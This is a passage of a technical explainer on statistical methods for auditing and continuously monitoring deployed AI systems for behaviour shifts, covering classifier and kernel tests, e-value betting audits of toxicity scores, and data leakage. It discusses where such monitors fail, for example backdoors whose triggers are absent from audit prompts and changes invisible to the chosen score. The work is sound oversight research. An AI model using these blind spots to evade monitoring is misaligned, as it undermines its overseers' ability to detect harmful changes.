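All four high scores belong to monitored outputs. Both averages detect a shift at the 5% level, but accuracy hardly reflects it, since half of all shuffles do at least as well. The changed score was already on the wrong side of one half, so accuracy stays the same. A single output can move the mean of f by at most one sixth, but log odds have no upper limit, so one confident mistake removes most of the evidence from their average. Averaging f is safer when the classifier is prone to such mistakes.

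These p-values are based only on shuffles in which the monitored group scores higher. Counting differences in both directions would double the p-values. Kübler and colleagues recommend the one-sided version because training has already determined which sample should score higher.

In the witness paper, Kübler and colleagues also argued that ordinary classifier training is only indirectly related to power, and trained h to maximise the signal-to-noise ratio itself. A year later, Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, proved that ordinary training is enough. Label the reference outputs 0 and the monitored outputs 1, and measure the average squared gap between h(z) and the label. With samples of equal size, the smallest value one can reach by shifting and rescaling h is

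squared error = ¼ / (1 + SNR²),

so the function with the lowest error also has the highest signal-to-noise ratio. An error of 0.25 means no signal. An error of 0.24 looks hardly better, but it corresponds to an SNR² of 1/24, and about 150 held-out outputs then give 80% power. The best h is the true probability that z came from the monitored system. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, has the same minimum, so standard software can train the witness.

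The 2022 test uses AutoGluon, a program that selects, tunes and combines models automatically, to train the classifier within five minutes. Kübler and colleagues tried it on 33 artificial shifts in each of two image collections, including added noise, rotations and the removal of one class. With 500 images in each sample, the average power was 61% when the test used the classifier's probabilities and 51% when it rounded them. A test from an earlier benchmark, which also rounded but used one fixed classifier design, reached 42%. Keeping the probabilities therefore raised power about as much as training the classifier better did. With 10,000 images, the probabilities gave almost no advantage over rounding (87% against 86%).

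Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, average the log odds over one sample. They retrain the classifier after every shuffle, as Friedman did, instead of holding data out. They also propose the variance of the scores as a statistic, since the ideal score is the same for every output if nothing has shifted. In one experiment, they compared positive with negative film reviews after removing the 50 most influential words, such as "worst" and "excellent". With 75 reviews of each kind, the log odds of a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) gave the most powerful of five tests, ahead of two accuracy tests and an MMD test. In another, the two samples had 100 variables, only one of which differed in the shape of its distribution. The random forest's log odds again did best, while the MMD test failed.

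These results probably overstate how well the method works. Cai and colleagues used random forests and support vector machines because these had performed best among several classifiers, and they report that they could always find a classifier whose test beat the others. An auditor must choose a classifier before knowing which will succeed, although cross-validation on the training data can help.

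### Learned kernels

Kernel tests compare outputs in pairs. A kernel k(x, y) is a function that measures how similar two outputs are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), equals 1 for outputs with identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as the distance between the embeddings grows, at a rate set by the length scale σ. Let X and X′ be two independent outputs from the baseline, and Y and Y′ two from the monitored system. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the square root of

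MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)],

where E denotes the average over random draws. The first two terms measure similarity within each system and the last measures similarity between them. If the distributions are identical, the terms cancel and the MMD is 0. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the MMD is 0 only if they are identical. The analyst estimates each term by averaging over pairs in the samples and calibrates the result with a permutation test.

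The MMD can equivalently be defined as the largest difference in means, |E h(X) − E h(Y)|, over a family of functions h determined by the kernel, hence the name "maximum mean discrepancy". Up to sign and scale, the function that attains this maximum scores each output by its average similarity to monitored outputs minus its average similarity to reference outputs. An MMD test therefore also compares mean scores, but the scores come from similarities instead of a trained classifier.

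Liu and colleagues show that the classifier tests are themselves MMD tests with particular kernels. Take k(x, y) = h(x)h(y). Because X and X′ are independent, E[k(X, X′)] is the square of the mean of h under the baseline, and the other terms work out similarly, so

MMD² = (mean_P h)² + (mean_Q h)² − 2(mean_P h)(mean_Q h) = (mean_P h − mean_Q h)².

When the kernel is the product of two outputs' scores, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the squared difference in mean scores. For accuracy, the kernel is ¼ when the classifier flags both outputs as "monitored" and 0 otherwise. The MMD is then half the difference between the shares of monitored and reference outputs that the classifier flags, which equals the distance of accuracy from one half. Suppose the classifier flags four of six monitored outputs and three of six reference outputs. Half the difference in shares is 1/12, and accuracy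 is 7/12, which is 1/12 above one half.

If a classifier test is an MMD test with a very simple kernel, a richer kernel might do better. A plain Gaussian kernel has a weakness of its own, which is that it applies the same length scale everywhere. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two distributions that each consist of nine clusters with the same centres. The clusters are round in one distribution, while in the other each has its own shape. To adapt the kernel to local differences like these, they use a neural network φ that converts each output to a list of features:

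k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y).

Here κ is a Gaussian kernel on the features, and q is a Gaussian kernel on the original data. The constant ε, between 0 and 1, ensures that the MMD stays above 0 for any difference between the distributions, even if training goes badly. Liu and colleagues train this deep kernel to maximise

J = MMD²/σ_J,

where σ_J measures the random variation of the estimated MMD² when the distributions differ. For large samples, the kernel with the highest J gives close to the highest power. Once training is over, the analyst computes the MMD and its permutation threshold on held-out data.

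Liu and colleagues compared this test with others on several data sets. The table gives the share of trials in which each test detected a real difference, at a 5% false-alarm rate. The Higgs rows compare particle collisions that produce Higgs bosons with collisions that do not, using four measurements that carry little information about the difference. The digit rows compare handwritten digits with imitations from a neural network. The photograph row compares CIFAR-10, a standard collection for testing image classifiers, with CIFAR-10.1, a later sample of the same kind. The other researchers who assembled CIFAR-10.1 had not found a difference with an accuracy test.

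| Comparison | Accuracy | Mean log odds | MMD, Gaussian kernel | MMD, deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs, 3,000 observations | 0.257 | 0.399 | 0.376 | 0.403 |
| Higgs, 5,000 observations | 0.592 | 0.447 | 0.659 | 0.699 |
| Digits, 200 images | 0.193 | 0.234 | 0.188 | 0.555 |
| Digits, 400 images | 0.646 | 0.706 | 0.363 | 0.996 |
| Photographs, about 1,000 held-out images | 0.452 | 0.529 | 0.316 | 0.744 |

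The deep kernel has the highest power in every row, although its advantage over the mean log odds is not statistically significant on the Higgs data. The mean log odds do worse than accuracy on 5,000 Higgs observations, so keeping the scores does not always help.

Liu and colleagues also varied the kernel and the training objective separately. With ordinary cross-entropy training, average power over four data sets was 0.553 for accuracy, 0.658 for the mean log odds and 0.597 for a deep kernel. Training for power instead raised power to 0.704 for the mean log odds and 0.761 for the deep kernel. The deep kernel therefore outperformed the mean log odds only when both were trained for power.

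Liu and colleagues argue that a deep kernel should beat a classifier because a classifier test fixes its whole scoring function on the training data, whereas a kernel test fixes only the features and uses the held-out outputs to determine how the two samples differ in those features. In the witness paper, Kübler and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that features carrying little information about the shift mainly add noise to the statistic, so they prefer to learn a single witness from the training data and use the held-out data only to compare its mean values in the two samples. Their witness tests outperformed the deep kernel on data sets that Liu and colleagues had used. In the later benchmark of image shifts, the deep kernel's average power with 500 images was 48%, against 61% for AutoML with probabilities. That comparison favours AutoML somewhat, because AutoML was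 tuned to each shift while the deep kernel kept the settings that Liu and colleagues had chosen for their own image experiments.

A newer experiment suggests that the features matter more than the choice between these statistics. In *A Unified Data Representation Learning for Non-parametric Two-sample Testing*, Tian, Peng and colleagues (2024) train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a short code and then reconstructs the image from that code. They train it on all the data, including the held-out part, but without the labels that say which sample each image came from. This doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, because shuffling the labels would leave the codes unchanged. On real and computer-generated photographs, using these codes raised the average power of the mean log odds from 0.500 to 0.660 and that of the deep kernel from 0.592 to 0.674, which removed most of the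 deep kernel's lead. On handwritten digits, the mean log odds with these codes had slightly higher power than the deep kernel (0.895 against 0.884).

### The likelihood ratio

If an auditor knew the exact output distributions of the two systems, P and Q, the best test statistic would be the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed sample under Q divided by its probability under P. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test at a fixed false-alarm rate has more power than the one that raises an alarm when this ratio exceeds a threshold.

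In the proof, a test is the set of samples that trigger an alarm. Adding a sample to the set raises the false-alarm rate by the sample's probability under P and raises the power by its probability under Q. To get the most power within a given false-alarm limit, one adds the samples with the highest ratio of probability under Q to probability under P until the limit is reached.

For independent outputs, the likelihood ratio of the sample is the product of the ratios Q(z)/P(z) of its outputs, so its logarithm is the sum of ln(Q(z)/P(z)). Suppose the baseline recommends a product in 0.1% of its answers and the monitored system does so in 2.1%. Each recommendation adds ln(0.021/0.001) = 3.04 to the sum. Any other answer adds ln(0.979/0.999) = −0.02, so it takes about 150 of them to offset one recommendation.

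An auditor has samples rather than known distributions, but a classifier can estimate the ratio from them. Suppose it trains on equal numbers of outputs from the two systems. Cross-entropy adds a loss of −ln f(z) for each monitored output and −ln(1 − f(z)) for each reference output. The average loss at a particular z is therefore proportional to

−Q(z) ln f(z) − P(z) ln(1 − f(z)).

Setting the derivative with respect to f(z) to zero gives Q(z)/f(z) = P(z)/(1 − f(z)), or

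f(z) / (1 − f(z)) = Q(z) / P(z).

The right-hand side is the density ratio, which is how many times as probable an output is under the monitored system as under the baseline. With balanced training data, a score of 0.9 means that the output is nine times as probable. If the training data contain twice as many monitored outputs as baseline outputs, the odds on the left are double the density ratio, so the analyst divides them by two.

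The log odds therefore estimate the quantity that is optimal according to the lemma, so P and Q need not be estimated separately. Cheng and Cloninger identify three sources of error in this estimate: the network may be unable to represent the true ratio, the training data are finite, and training may stop short of the best fit. Cai and colleagues prove that their test approaches the greatest possible power as the samples grow if the estimated probabilities approach the true ones uniformly over all outputs, a condition they call "somewhat strong and artificial".

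Averaging the log odds of f is best under the lemma, while averaging f itself is best under the AutoML result, because the two results apply to different situations. The lemma assumes that both distributions are known, so the reference sample adds no information and the statistic uses only the monitored outputs. The AutoML result is about the difference between two sample means, in samples large enough for the normal approximation. For a faint shift, the choice of function makes little difference, because f is near one half, where its log odds are almost exactly 4(f − ½). At f = 0.55, the log odds are 0.2007 and the approximation gives 0.2.

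D'Agnolo and Wulzer (2018), in *Learning New Physics from a Machine*, obtain the likelihood ratio from the training itself. Their method, the New Physics Learning Machine, compares the data from a particle physics experiment with a large reference sample that usually comes from a simulation of the known laws. It represents the distribution of the data as Q(z) = P(z)e^(g(z)), where g is a neural network, so that g is the log ratio. The test statistic is twice the log of the likelihood ratio between the best-fitting g and g = 0, which means no shift:

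t = 2 max over g of [ Σ_monitored g(z) − (N₀/N_R) Σ_reference (e^(g(z)) − 1) ].

N_R is the size of the reference sample, and N₀ is the number of monitored events expected if nothing has shifted. In physics, the number of events can itself reveal a shift. The first sum grows when g is high at the monitored events. The second sum estimates how many additional events the fitted distribution predicts, and it penalises high values of g where the reference events lie. The training loss is the expression in brackets with its sign reversed, so t is −2 times the final loss.

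The invented scores show how strong the penalty is. With their log odds as g and N₀ = N_R, the first sum is 10.22 and the second is −0.14, so twice the difference is 20.7. When one reference score is changed to 0.999, that output alone contributes 998 to the second sum, and the result falls to about −1,975. Training would never end there, because setting g to 0 everywhere gives a higher value, 0. A monitored event with no reference events nearby carries no such penalty, so g could grow without limit there. D'Agnolo and Wulzer prevent this by capping the network's weights.

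The method needs no held-out data, but t is usually well above zero even when nothing has shifted, because the network also fits random fluctuations. The analyst retrains the network on many baseline samples to learn how large t becomes by chance.

In the main experiment of D'Agnolo and Wulzer, the baseline produces about 2,000 events with values between 0 and 1, most of them close to 0. The shift adds an average of 10 events in a narrow peak around 0.8, where the baseline would produce about two. No classifier can exceed 50.25% accuracy on this shift, and testing whether accuracy exceeds chance would require about 250,000 held-out events for 80% power at the 5% level. With a reference sample of 200,000 and a network of four hidden neurons, the median result was 3.2σ, physicists' notation for a p-value of about 0.0007. The ideal test, which uses the true likelihood ratio, reached 4.7σ, or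 about one in a million. The corresponding results were 3.1σ and 4.4σ for a broad excess of 90 events, and 2.6σ and 4.1σ for a peak of 35 events among the common values. In all three cases, the result without advance knowledge of the shift was about 1.5σ lower than that of the ideal test.

D'Agnolo and Wulzer also tried estimating the log ratio with cross-entropy, but maximum likelihood performed better in all their examples. The test became much less sensitive when they added a second variable with the same distribution in both samples. The median result for the peak at 0.8 fell from 3.2σ to 1.4σ, and doubling the data raised it only to 2.3σ. A text embedding has hundreds of variables, many of which may be irrelevant to any particular shift.

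## Monitoring a deployed system continuously

An auditor trying to catch a fault like the one of August 2025 does not know when it will begin, so they have to keep testing. The tests described so far limit the false-alarm rate of a single decision, on samples whose size the analyst fixed in advance. Suppose the auditor runs a 5% test on a fresh batch of outputs every day. If the system never changes, the probability of no alarms in n days is 0.95ⁿ, which is 49% after two weeks and 21% after 30 days. Over a year, the auditor should expect about 18 false alarms.

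Adding each day's outputs to one growing sample and retesting the whole sample slows the build-up of false alarms but doesn't stop it. If a two-sided test of an average is run at the 5% level at ten evenly spaced points, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it approaches 100% if the testing never ends. The auditor could compensate by dividing the 5% among all the tests, but a year of daily tests would leave only 0.014% for each, and the auditor would have to decide beforehand how long the monitoring will last.

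### Testing by betting

Testing by betting replaces the separate verdicts with one running total. The auditor places imaginary bets against the null hypothesis, starting with a wealth of W₀ = 1. Before each batch of outputs arrives, the auditor fixes a rule that will turn the batch into a betting score S_t, a number that is never negative. The score then multiplies the wealth:

W_t = W_{t−1} × S_t.

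The rule must be fair, meaning that if nothing has shifted, the expected score is at most 1, whatever happened in earlier batches. A quantity with this property is called an e-variable, and its observed value is called an e-value. The auditor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted false-alarm rate, so a 5% rate gives a threshold of 20.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, gives the guarantee. If nothing has shifted,

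P(W_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the auditor stops betting once the wealth reaches 20. Fair bets cannot raise the expected wealth above its starting value of 1, and stopping early doesn't change that. If the wealth reaches 20 with probability p, its expected value is at least 20p, so p is at most 1/20.

The 5% therefore covers the entire monitoring period. The auditor can check the results after every batch, stop at any point, or collect more data after an inconclusive result. The auditor can also choose new prompts based on earlier answers, and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) builds a framework for searching for failures this way. Ville's inequality doesn't guarantee that the auditor will detect a real shift, which depends on how well the auditor bets.

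Take a pass-or-fail evaluation in which every prompt goes to both systems. An auditor who suspects a decline multiplies the wealth by 1.2 when only the baseline passes, by 0.8 when only the monitored system passes, and by 1 when the results agree. With equal pass rates the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely, so the bet is fair. Suppose the baseline passes 50% of the time and the monitored system 40%, independently. Only the baseline passes on 30% of prompts and only the monitored system on 20%, so the average change in log wealth per prompt is

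0.30 ln 1.2 + 0.20 ln 0.8 = 0.010.

An alarm requires a log wealth of ln 20 = 3.0, which takes about 300 prompts on average. The number varies by chance, and half of all runs would end within about 230 prompts and 80% within about 440. A single one-sided test of the two pass rates needs about 300 prompts for 80% power. Monitoring that allows checks at any time therefore needs nearly 50% more prompts for the same power, although many runs finish early.

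### Betting with a classifier

If an auditor doesn't know in advance what to bet on, a classifier can supply the bets. *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Pandeva, Bakker and colleagues, 2022) describes one such method, the classifier e-value test (E-C2ST). The auditor trains the classifier only on past batches, uses its scores to bet on the next batch, and then adds that batch to the training data. The bet is fair because the classifier is already fixed when the new batch arrives. Each output serves first for testing and later for training, so the auditor doesn't have to choose how many outputs to hold out permanently.

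In a batch with equal numbers from both systems, each monitored output multiplies the wealth by 2f(z) and each reference output multiplies it by 2(1 − f(z)). Each factor is the probability the classifier gave the correct label, divided by the one half that guessing would give. (If the numbers are unequal, the divisor is that label's share of the batch.) The average growth in log wealth per output is therefore ln 2 minus the cross-entropy on the new batch. The wealth grows when the cross-entropy is below ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the loss of a classifier that always returns 0.5.

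The twelve invented scores from the previous section give a wealth of 10.6. Dividing 1 by the wealth gives a valid p-value, here 0.094, whereas the permutation test on the mean scores gave 0.021. With so few outputs, the anytime guarantee makes the p-value noticeably larger. Changing one reference score to 0.999 weakens the evidence far more, because that output then multiplies the wealth by 0.002, leaving a wealth of 0.024.

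To limit such losses, Pandeva and colleagues mix the classifier's probabilities with those of guessing. If guessing has a weight of one half, no single output in a balanced batch can reduce the wealth by more than half. With this weight, the twelve scores give 3.9, or 2.1 after the change. The test starts with a weight of one half, and after each batch it switches to the weight that would have increased the wealth the most on that batch.

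In experiments on artificial clusters, face photographs and handwritten digits, E-C2ST reached full power with less data than three classifier tests that use a fixed split, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. On the faces, it had lower power than the others at the smallest sample sizes. The comparison probably favours E-C2ST because the other tests used only a seventh of the data for testing, whereas an even split is better for detecting faint shifts, at least in the idealised case described earlier. E-C2ST generally needed the least data with batches of 16 or 32 images. Larger batches required fewer rounds of training but more images, while batches of eight reduced power on the digits, probably because training became unstable.

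Low cross-entropy and rapid growth in wealth are related but separate aims when a network is imperfect. In *Deep anytime-valid hypothesis testing*, Pandeva, Forré and colleagues (2023) train a network g for growth directly. For each pair of a reference output x and a monitored output y, the wealth changes by the factor

1 + g(x) − g(y).

The factor 1 + g(x) − g(y) is always positive because g takes values between −q and q, with q below one half. If nothing has shifted, g(x) and g(y) have the same average, so the expected factor is 1 for any g. Training maximises the average natural logarithm of the factor on past data. It uses the logarithm because gains and losses multiply, so a strategy that maximised expected wealth would accept bets that can lose nearly all of it.

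This test can work well on rare behaviour. Suppose again that the monitored system recommends a product in 2% of answers and the baseline never does. A network that had learned this difference perfectly would give recommendations a value near −½ and all other answers a value near ½. Each recommendation would then almost double the wealth, while pairs of ordinary answers would leave it unchanged, so the fifth recommendation would take the wealth past 20. An auditor who counts recommendations in a sample of fixed size also needs five, so continuous monitoring requires no more in this ideal case. A real network would first need enough recommendations to learn from.

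A betting test is certain to detect a deviation eventually if its expected log growth on new data stays positive and, if it shrinks, shrinks more slowly than about √(ln t / t) after t batches. This does not guarantee early detection. In one experiment, the tests used an image classifier's final outputs to distinguish ordinary photographs from deliberately altered ones. The standard accuracy test had the highest power with little data, but the betting tests overtook it as data accumulated. An auditor who has to make one decision from a small sample may be better off with the standard test.

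### Auditing a language model's behaviour scores

Richter and colleagues apply this method to language models. Each prompt goes to the baseline and to the system under test, and both answers get a behaviour score, for example for toxicity. The network bets on these scores, which is much easier than finding differences between texts. If b_t is the baseline's score and b′_t the monitored system's, the betting score is

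S_t = (1 + φ(b_t) − φ(b′_t)) / e^ε,

where φ is a small neural network with the same limits on its values as g above, and ε is the tolerance. The audit runs as follows:

1. Set the wealth to 1.
2. Send the next prompt to both systems and score both answers.
3. Compute S_t with the network from the previous round and multiply the wealth by it.
4. If the wealth is at least 1/α, report a shift and stop.
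5. Otherwise retrain the network on all the scores so far, so as to maximise the sum of ln(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)), and return to step 2.

If prompts arrive in batches, S_t is the product over the batch. The audit requires only the ability to send prompts, so a regulator could run it on a commercial endpoint.

In the main experiment, Richter and colleagues started with three safety-trained models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned each on unsafe answers to undo that training and saved ten altered checkpoints along the way. Perspective API, an automatic service, scored the toxicity of the models' continuations. With a tolerance of zero and a 5% false-alarm limit, they compared each checkpoint with its original 48 times, using up to 2,000 prompts in batches of 100. The audit detected almost 80% of the shifts even for the checkpoints closest to the original. Detecting shifts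 in more distant checkpoints took fewer prompts.

To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself under different random seeds, 24 times and with up to 4,000 prompts. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models. They also compared each of the ten altered Llama checkpoints with itself. Nine produced no false alarms, and the tenth produced two in 24 runs (8%). That result is consistent with the 5% limit, because a test with a true rate of 5% produces two or more false alarms in 24 runs about a third of the time. But zero in 24 is also compatible with a true rate as high as 12%, so Ville's inequality is a stronger reason to trust the limit than these runs are.

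The same caution applies to their demonstration of repeated testing. They reran the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a classical comparison of two cumulative distributions, after every batch of 25 prompts. It produced two false alarms in 24 runs for each of two models and none for the third. The betting test produced one across all three models. The difference is in the expected direction but small.

The audit can find only changes that affect the chosen behaviour score. A system that began to recommend products politely could have exactly the same toxicity scores as before, and no number of prompts would then reveal the change. Richter and colleagues also warn that the audit is not designed for backdoors, behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. If the prompts don't include the trigger, the scores contain no evidence of the backdoor. Random errors in the score are less serious.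 When the researchers added noise to the toxicity scores, detection took longer but eventually reached the same rate. A score only loosely related to the behaviour of interest can still be useful, but an alarm may then reflect a change in something else. In the version without a tolerance, an auditor can widen the audit's coverage by giving the network several scores at once.

### The tolerance parameter

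The tolerance ε refers to what Richter and colleagues call the neural net distance,

D = max over φ of E[φ(b) − φ(b′)],

the largest difference in average value that any permitted network can produce between the two sets of scores. If D is at most ε, the expected betting score is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. The bet is then fair, and the false-alarm limit applies to every pair of systems within the tolerance.

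Dividing by e^ε reduces the growth in log wealth by ε per prompt. In the pass-rate example, log wealth grew by 0.0101 per prompt. A tolerance of 0.0038, which Richter and colleagues measured for a change in sampling settings, would reduce that growth to 0.0063 and raise the average wait from 300 prompts to about 475.

For pass-or-fail scores, D is just under the difference in pass rates, which is 0.1 here. If the tolerance ε is raised to 0.05, the shift is nearly twice as large as the auditor permits, yet the audit would almost never raise an alarm. No bet of this form can increase log wealth by more than 0.0101 per prompt before the tolerance is subtracted, so log wealth falls by at least 0.04 per prompt. This contradicts the claim by Richter and colleagues that some network achieves positive growth whenever D exceeds ε. The claim fails because the expected value of ln(1 + u) is smaller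 than that of u, and much smaller when the shift is faint.

A tolerance turns the null hypothesis into a family of distributions, and *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) points out that for some such families no betting monitor can detect a mismatch. Here, a different bet can detect it. With a small stake λ, the factor 1 + λ(φ(b) − φ(b′) − ε) is also fair for any D up to ε, and its log grows whenever D exceeds ε. In the example, it would grow by about 0.0024 per prompt, so an alarm would take about 1,200 prompts.

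The flaw affects the published experiments less than one might expect, because Richter and colleagues estimate distances from the geometric mean of the betting scores, which tracks the growth of the wealth more closely than it tracks D. Another problem is that the estimates for two of the altered Llama checkpoints kept rising as the network received more training data, until the data ran out. An auditor should therefore estimate the tolerance with about as many prompts as the audit itself will use.

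A second toxicity experiment audited versions of Llama 3 fine-tuned on five groups of unrelated tasks. At a tolerance of 0.0038, all 24 audits of each version detected a shift. The most toxic version, tuned on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, was even more toxic than the model deliberately tuned to refuse less. As the tolerance approached a version's estimated distance from the original model, the detection rate fell, as it should.

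The translation experiment shows how much an audit's result depends on the tolerance, ε. Richter and colleagues set ε to the distance between Llama 3 8B with plain prompts and the same model with worked examples in the prompt. The examples raised its average score for overlap with a correct translation only from 0.168 to 0.177, so ε was just 0.0072. Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, scored 0.297, and after 100 prompts the audit had distinguished it from Llama with plain prompts in nearly all of 32 runs.

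Larger models gave the opposite result. Worked examples raised the average score of Llama 3 70B from 0.079 to 0.121, and the tolerance became 0.0604. The larger Aya model averaged 0.123, over 50% higher than the plainly prompted Llama. Ten audits of up to 600 prompts found no shift beyond the tolerance, because the auditor had already declared a change of almost that size acceptable.

### Shifts that begin during monitoring

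Richter and colleagues compare two systems that stay fixed throughout the audit. On a live system the shift may come after a long period without change, and a single wealth process is then slow to detect it. In the pass-rate example, the log wealth falls by about 0.010 per prompt while the pass rates are still equal. After 1,000 such prompts it is near −10, so a shift that starts then takes about 1,300 more prompts to detect instead of 300. A trained network can limit the loss by betting less when it finds no difference, but it then has to learn the shift from data in which most of the monitored outputs came from the unchanged system. Restarting the test at every announced update resets the wealth to 1, but each restart adds another 5% risk of a false alarm and does not help with unannounced changes.

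An e-detector starts a new bet at every observation. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) develop a version with learned bets in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*. It adds up the wealth of all the bets so far:

M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) × (1 + λr_t), with M₀ = 0.

The 1 in the first bracket is the stake of the newest bet, and λ is the share of wealth at risk. The return r_t is a classifier's score for the new output minus its average score on a calibration set. This set is a small reference sample that the classifier never trains on, so the baseline system doesn't have to run alongside the monitored one. At each step the method estimates when a change is most likely to have happened, labels each output as before or after that point, and trains a classifier to separate the two groups.

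The guarantee is weaker than Ville's. With an alarm threshold of 1/α, the average number of observations before the first false alarm is at least 1/α. A threshold of 20 would therefore permit a false alarm about every 20 outputs. To guarantee an average of at least 10,000 outputs before a false alarm, the auditor needs a threshold of 10,000, whose natural logarithm is 9.2. If the logarithm of a bet's value grows by 0.01 per prompt, a bet placed when the shift begins takes about 900 prompts to reach that threshold, regardless of how long the system ran before the shift.

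Strictly, the guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows without limit, because a finite set only estimates the average score. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a set of 30 outputs was enough to keep false alarms as rare as intended. They also compared several learned monitors with monitors that used a fixed measure of change. In one test, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%. The learned monitors detected the change faster than the fixed ones, including one that measured similarity to a written description of ambience. The fastest used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the reviews.

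The experiments also used real notes from the rheumatology department of a university hospital, where an AI system drafts clinical notes and doctors edit them. The streams combined notes from the 60 days before and after a known model update. Again, all the learned monitors detected the change substantially faster than the fixed ones, but this time the best used embeddings, alone or with the proposed questions. The update had changed the whole structure of the drafts, and embeddings picked up this broad change sooner than individual questions did. All these shifts were large and sudden, so the experiments provide little evidence about small or gradual ones.

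A gradual shift is harder to detect because log wealth grows roughly in proportion to the square of the shift's size. Suppose the pass rate declines steadily from 50% to 40% over 1,000 prompts. Even with the best possible bet at each moment, wealth growing at its average rate would take about 970 prompts to reach an alarm threshold of 20, and by then the pass rate would have fallen almost to 40%. The auditor also has to keep the original reference sample, because a monitor that compares each week's outputs with the previous week's measures only a small change each time and may never raise an alarm.

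In live traffic, users change their questions in response to earlier answers. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that exchangeability is hard to justify for such data, and that monitoring should look for changes in how each interaction depends on the ones before it. An auditor who sends the same chosen prompts to both systems mostly avoids this problem, but doesn't observe what happens to real users.

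*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) shows how badly monitoring can fail when exchangeability does not hold. It applied an e-detector with a threshold of 10,000 to 135 runs of models that adapt themselves during use. Every run produced at least 193 alarms, and the median was 320. Even when its assumptions hold, the e-detector's guarantee covers only the time to the first false alarm, not the number that follow after restarts.

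## Overfitting to a finite reference sample

Every learned test uses a limited number of outputs, and a flexible classifier can fit chance patterns in those outputs as easily as a real shift. As long as the held-out data are independent of the training data, this overfitting only reduces the test's power. Otherwise, the memorised details also help the classifier on the held-out data, and the test reports shifts that don't exist.

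### Too little training data

Liu, Xu and colleagues' deep-kernel experiments compared the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with only 100 training images from each collection. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the accuracy test detected the difference in 5.9% of trials, whether it had 200 or 900 held-out images per collection. The classifier had learned almost nothing, and more held-out data cannot correct that. With 900 held-out images per collection, a deep kernel detected the difference in 42% of trials, and a Gaussian kernel with a tuned length scale detected it in 28%.

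Their remedy is to practise on related problems for which data are plentiful. They used the class labels of CIFAR-10's own training images to set up many practice comparisons and learned a good kernel for each. They then needed the 100 images from each collection only to weight these kernels. With 900 held-out images, power rose to 97%. Part of the gain came from the extra CIFAR-10 images, since a deep kernel trained on them without the practice comparisons reached 75%. An auditor who can easily sample the baseline could similarly change its instructions on purpose and learn to detect each change. This would not affect the false-alarm rate, but the test would be better at detecting shifts that resemble the practice ones, a bias that Liu, Lu and colleagues acknowledge.

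### How information leaks into the held-out data

With language models, the held-out data usually loses its independence from the training data when an auditor collects several answers to each prompt and then splits the answers at random. Suppose nothing has shifted, and an auditor draws 20 prompts for the baseline and 20 different prompts for the monitored system, then collects ten answers to each, for 200 answers per system. The auditor shuffles all 400 answers and trains on half of them, so each prompt has about five answers in each half. If one of the monitored system's prompts was about ferries, all ten ferry answers have the label "monitored". A classifier that learns this association from the training half will also correctly label the ferry answers in the held-out half.

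The classifier doesn't have to be good at this. If it recognises the subject of one held-out answer in five and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%,

or 120 correct out of 200. The coin-flip distribution gives that result a p-value of 0.003.

The remedy is to split by prompt, so that all the answers to a prompt go to the same side. In the example, the auditor trains on ten prompts from each system and holds out the other ten. Expected accuracy is now 50%, as it should be, but the p-value can still be wrong. Answers to one prompt resemble each other, so the classifier may well give all ten the same verdict. If it does this for every prompt, the result depends on 20 coin flips instead of 200. A 5% binomial test that treats the 200 answers as independent raises an alarm at 113 correct verdicts, which the classifier reaches by getting at least 12 of the 20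 prompts right. If it flags half of all prompts, this happens by chance 25% of the time, so the false-alarm rate is 25% instead of 5%. To calibrate the test correctly, the auditor shuffles the labels of whole prompts, keeping all ten answers together.

Sending the same prompts to both systems is better still. Each held-out prompt then has ten answers from the baseline and ten from the monitored system. The auditor shuffles labels within prompts by randomly splitting each prompt's twenty answers into two new groups of ten, then recomputes the statistic over all prompts. The subject of a prompt affects both groups equally and cancels out, so the test again has 200 useful comparisons instead of 20. An auditor with very few prompts can use the same ones for training and testing, provided that each set has equal numbers of answers from the two systems for every prompt and the shuffling stays within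 prompts.

Without that balance, shared prompts cause the opposite error. Suppose each of 200 prompts gets one answer from each system, and the auditor splits the 400 answers at random into two halves, one for training and one held out. For about half of the held-out answers, the other answer to the same prompt is in the training half, with the opposite label. A classifier that memorises subjects gets all of these wrong and half of the others right, so its accuracy is about 25%. The test would not flag a difference, and could miss a real shift.

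In live traffic, messages from the same session or user should be kept together. With the sticky routing of August 2025, messages from one session would have been no more independent than answers to one prompt.

Near-duplicate texts are a problem only when they come from the same draw. If a system often writes the same refusal, each refusal is still an independent draw, and memorising its label gives no advantage when nothing has shifted. But a retry that the software logged twice, a cached answer, or a conversation whose early turns reappear in every later record puts copies with the same label on both sides of the split. The auditor should switch off caching, remove repeated records by their request identifiers, and keep overlapping conversations together. Deleting every repeated text would hide a real shift in a system that has begun to repeat itself. *Neural-network-powered new-physics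 searches by predictive goodness of fit* (Lei, 2026) takes the same kind of precaution with simulated particle collisions. One of the networks learns from each collision and from copies with rescaled momenta, which always go to the same side of the split as the original.

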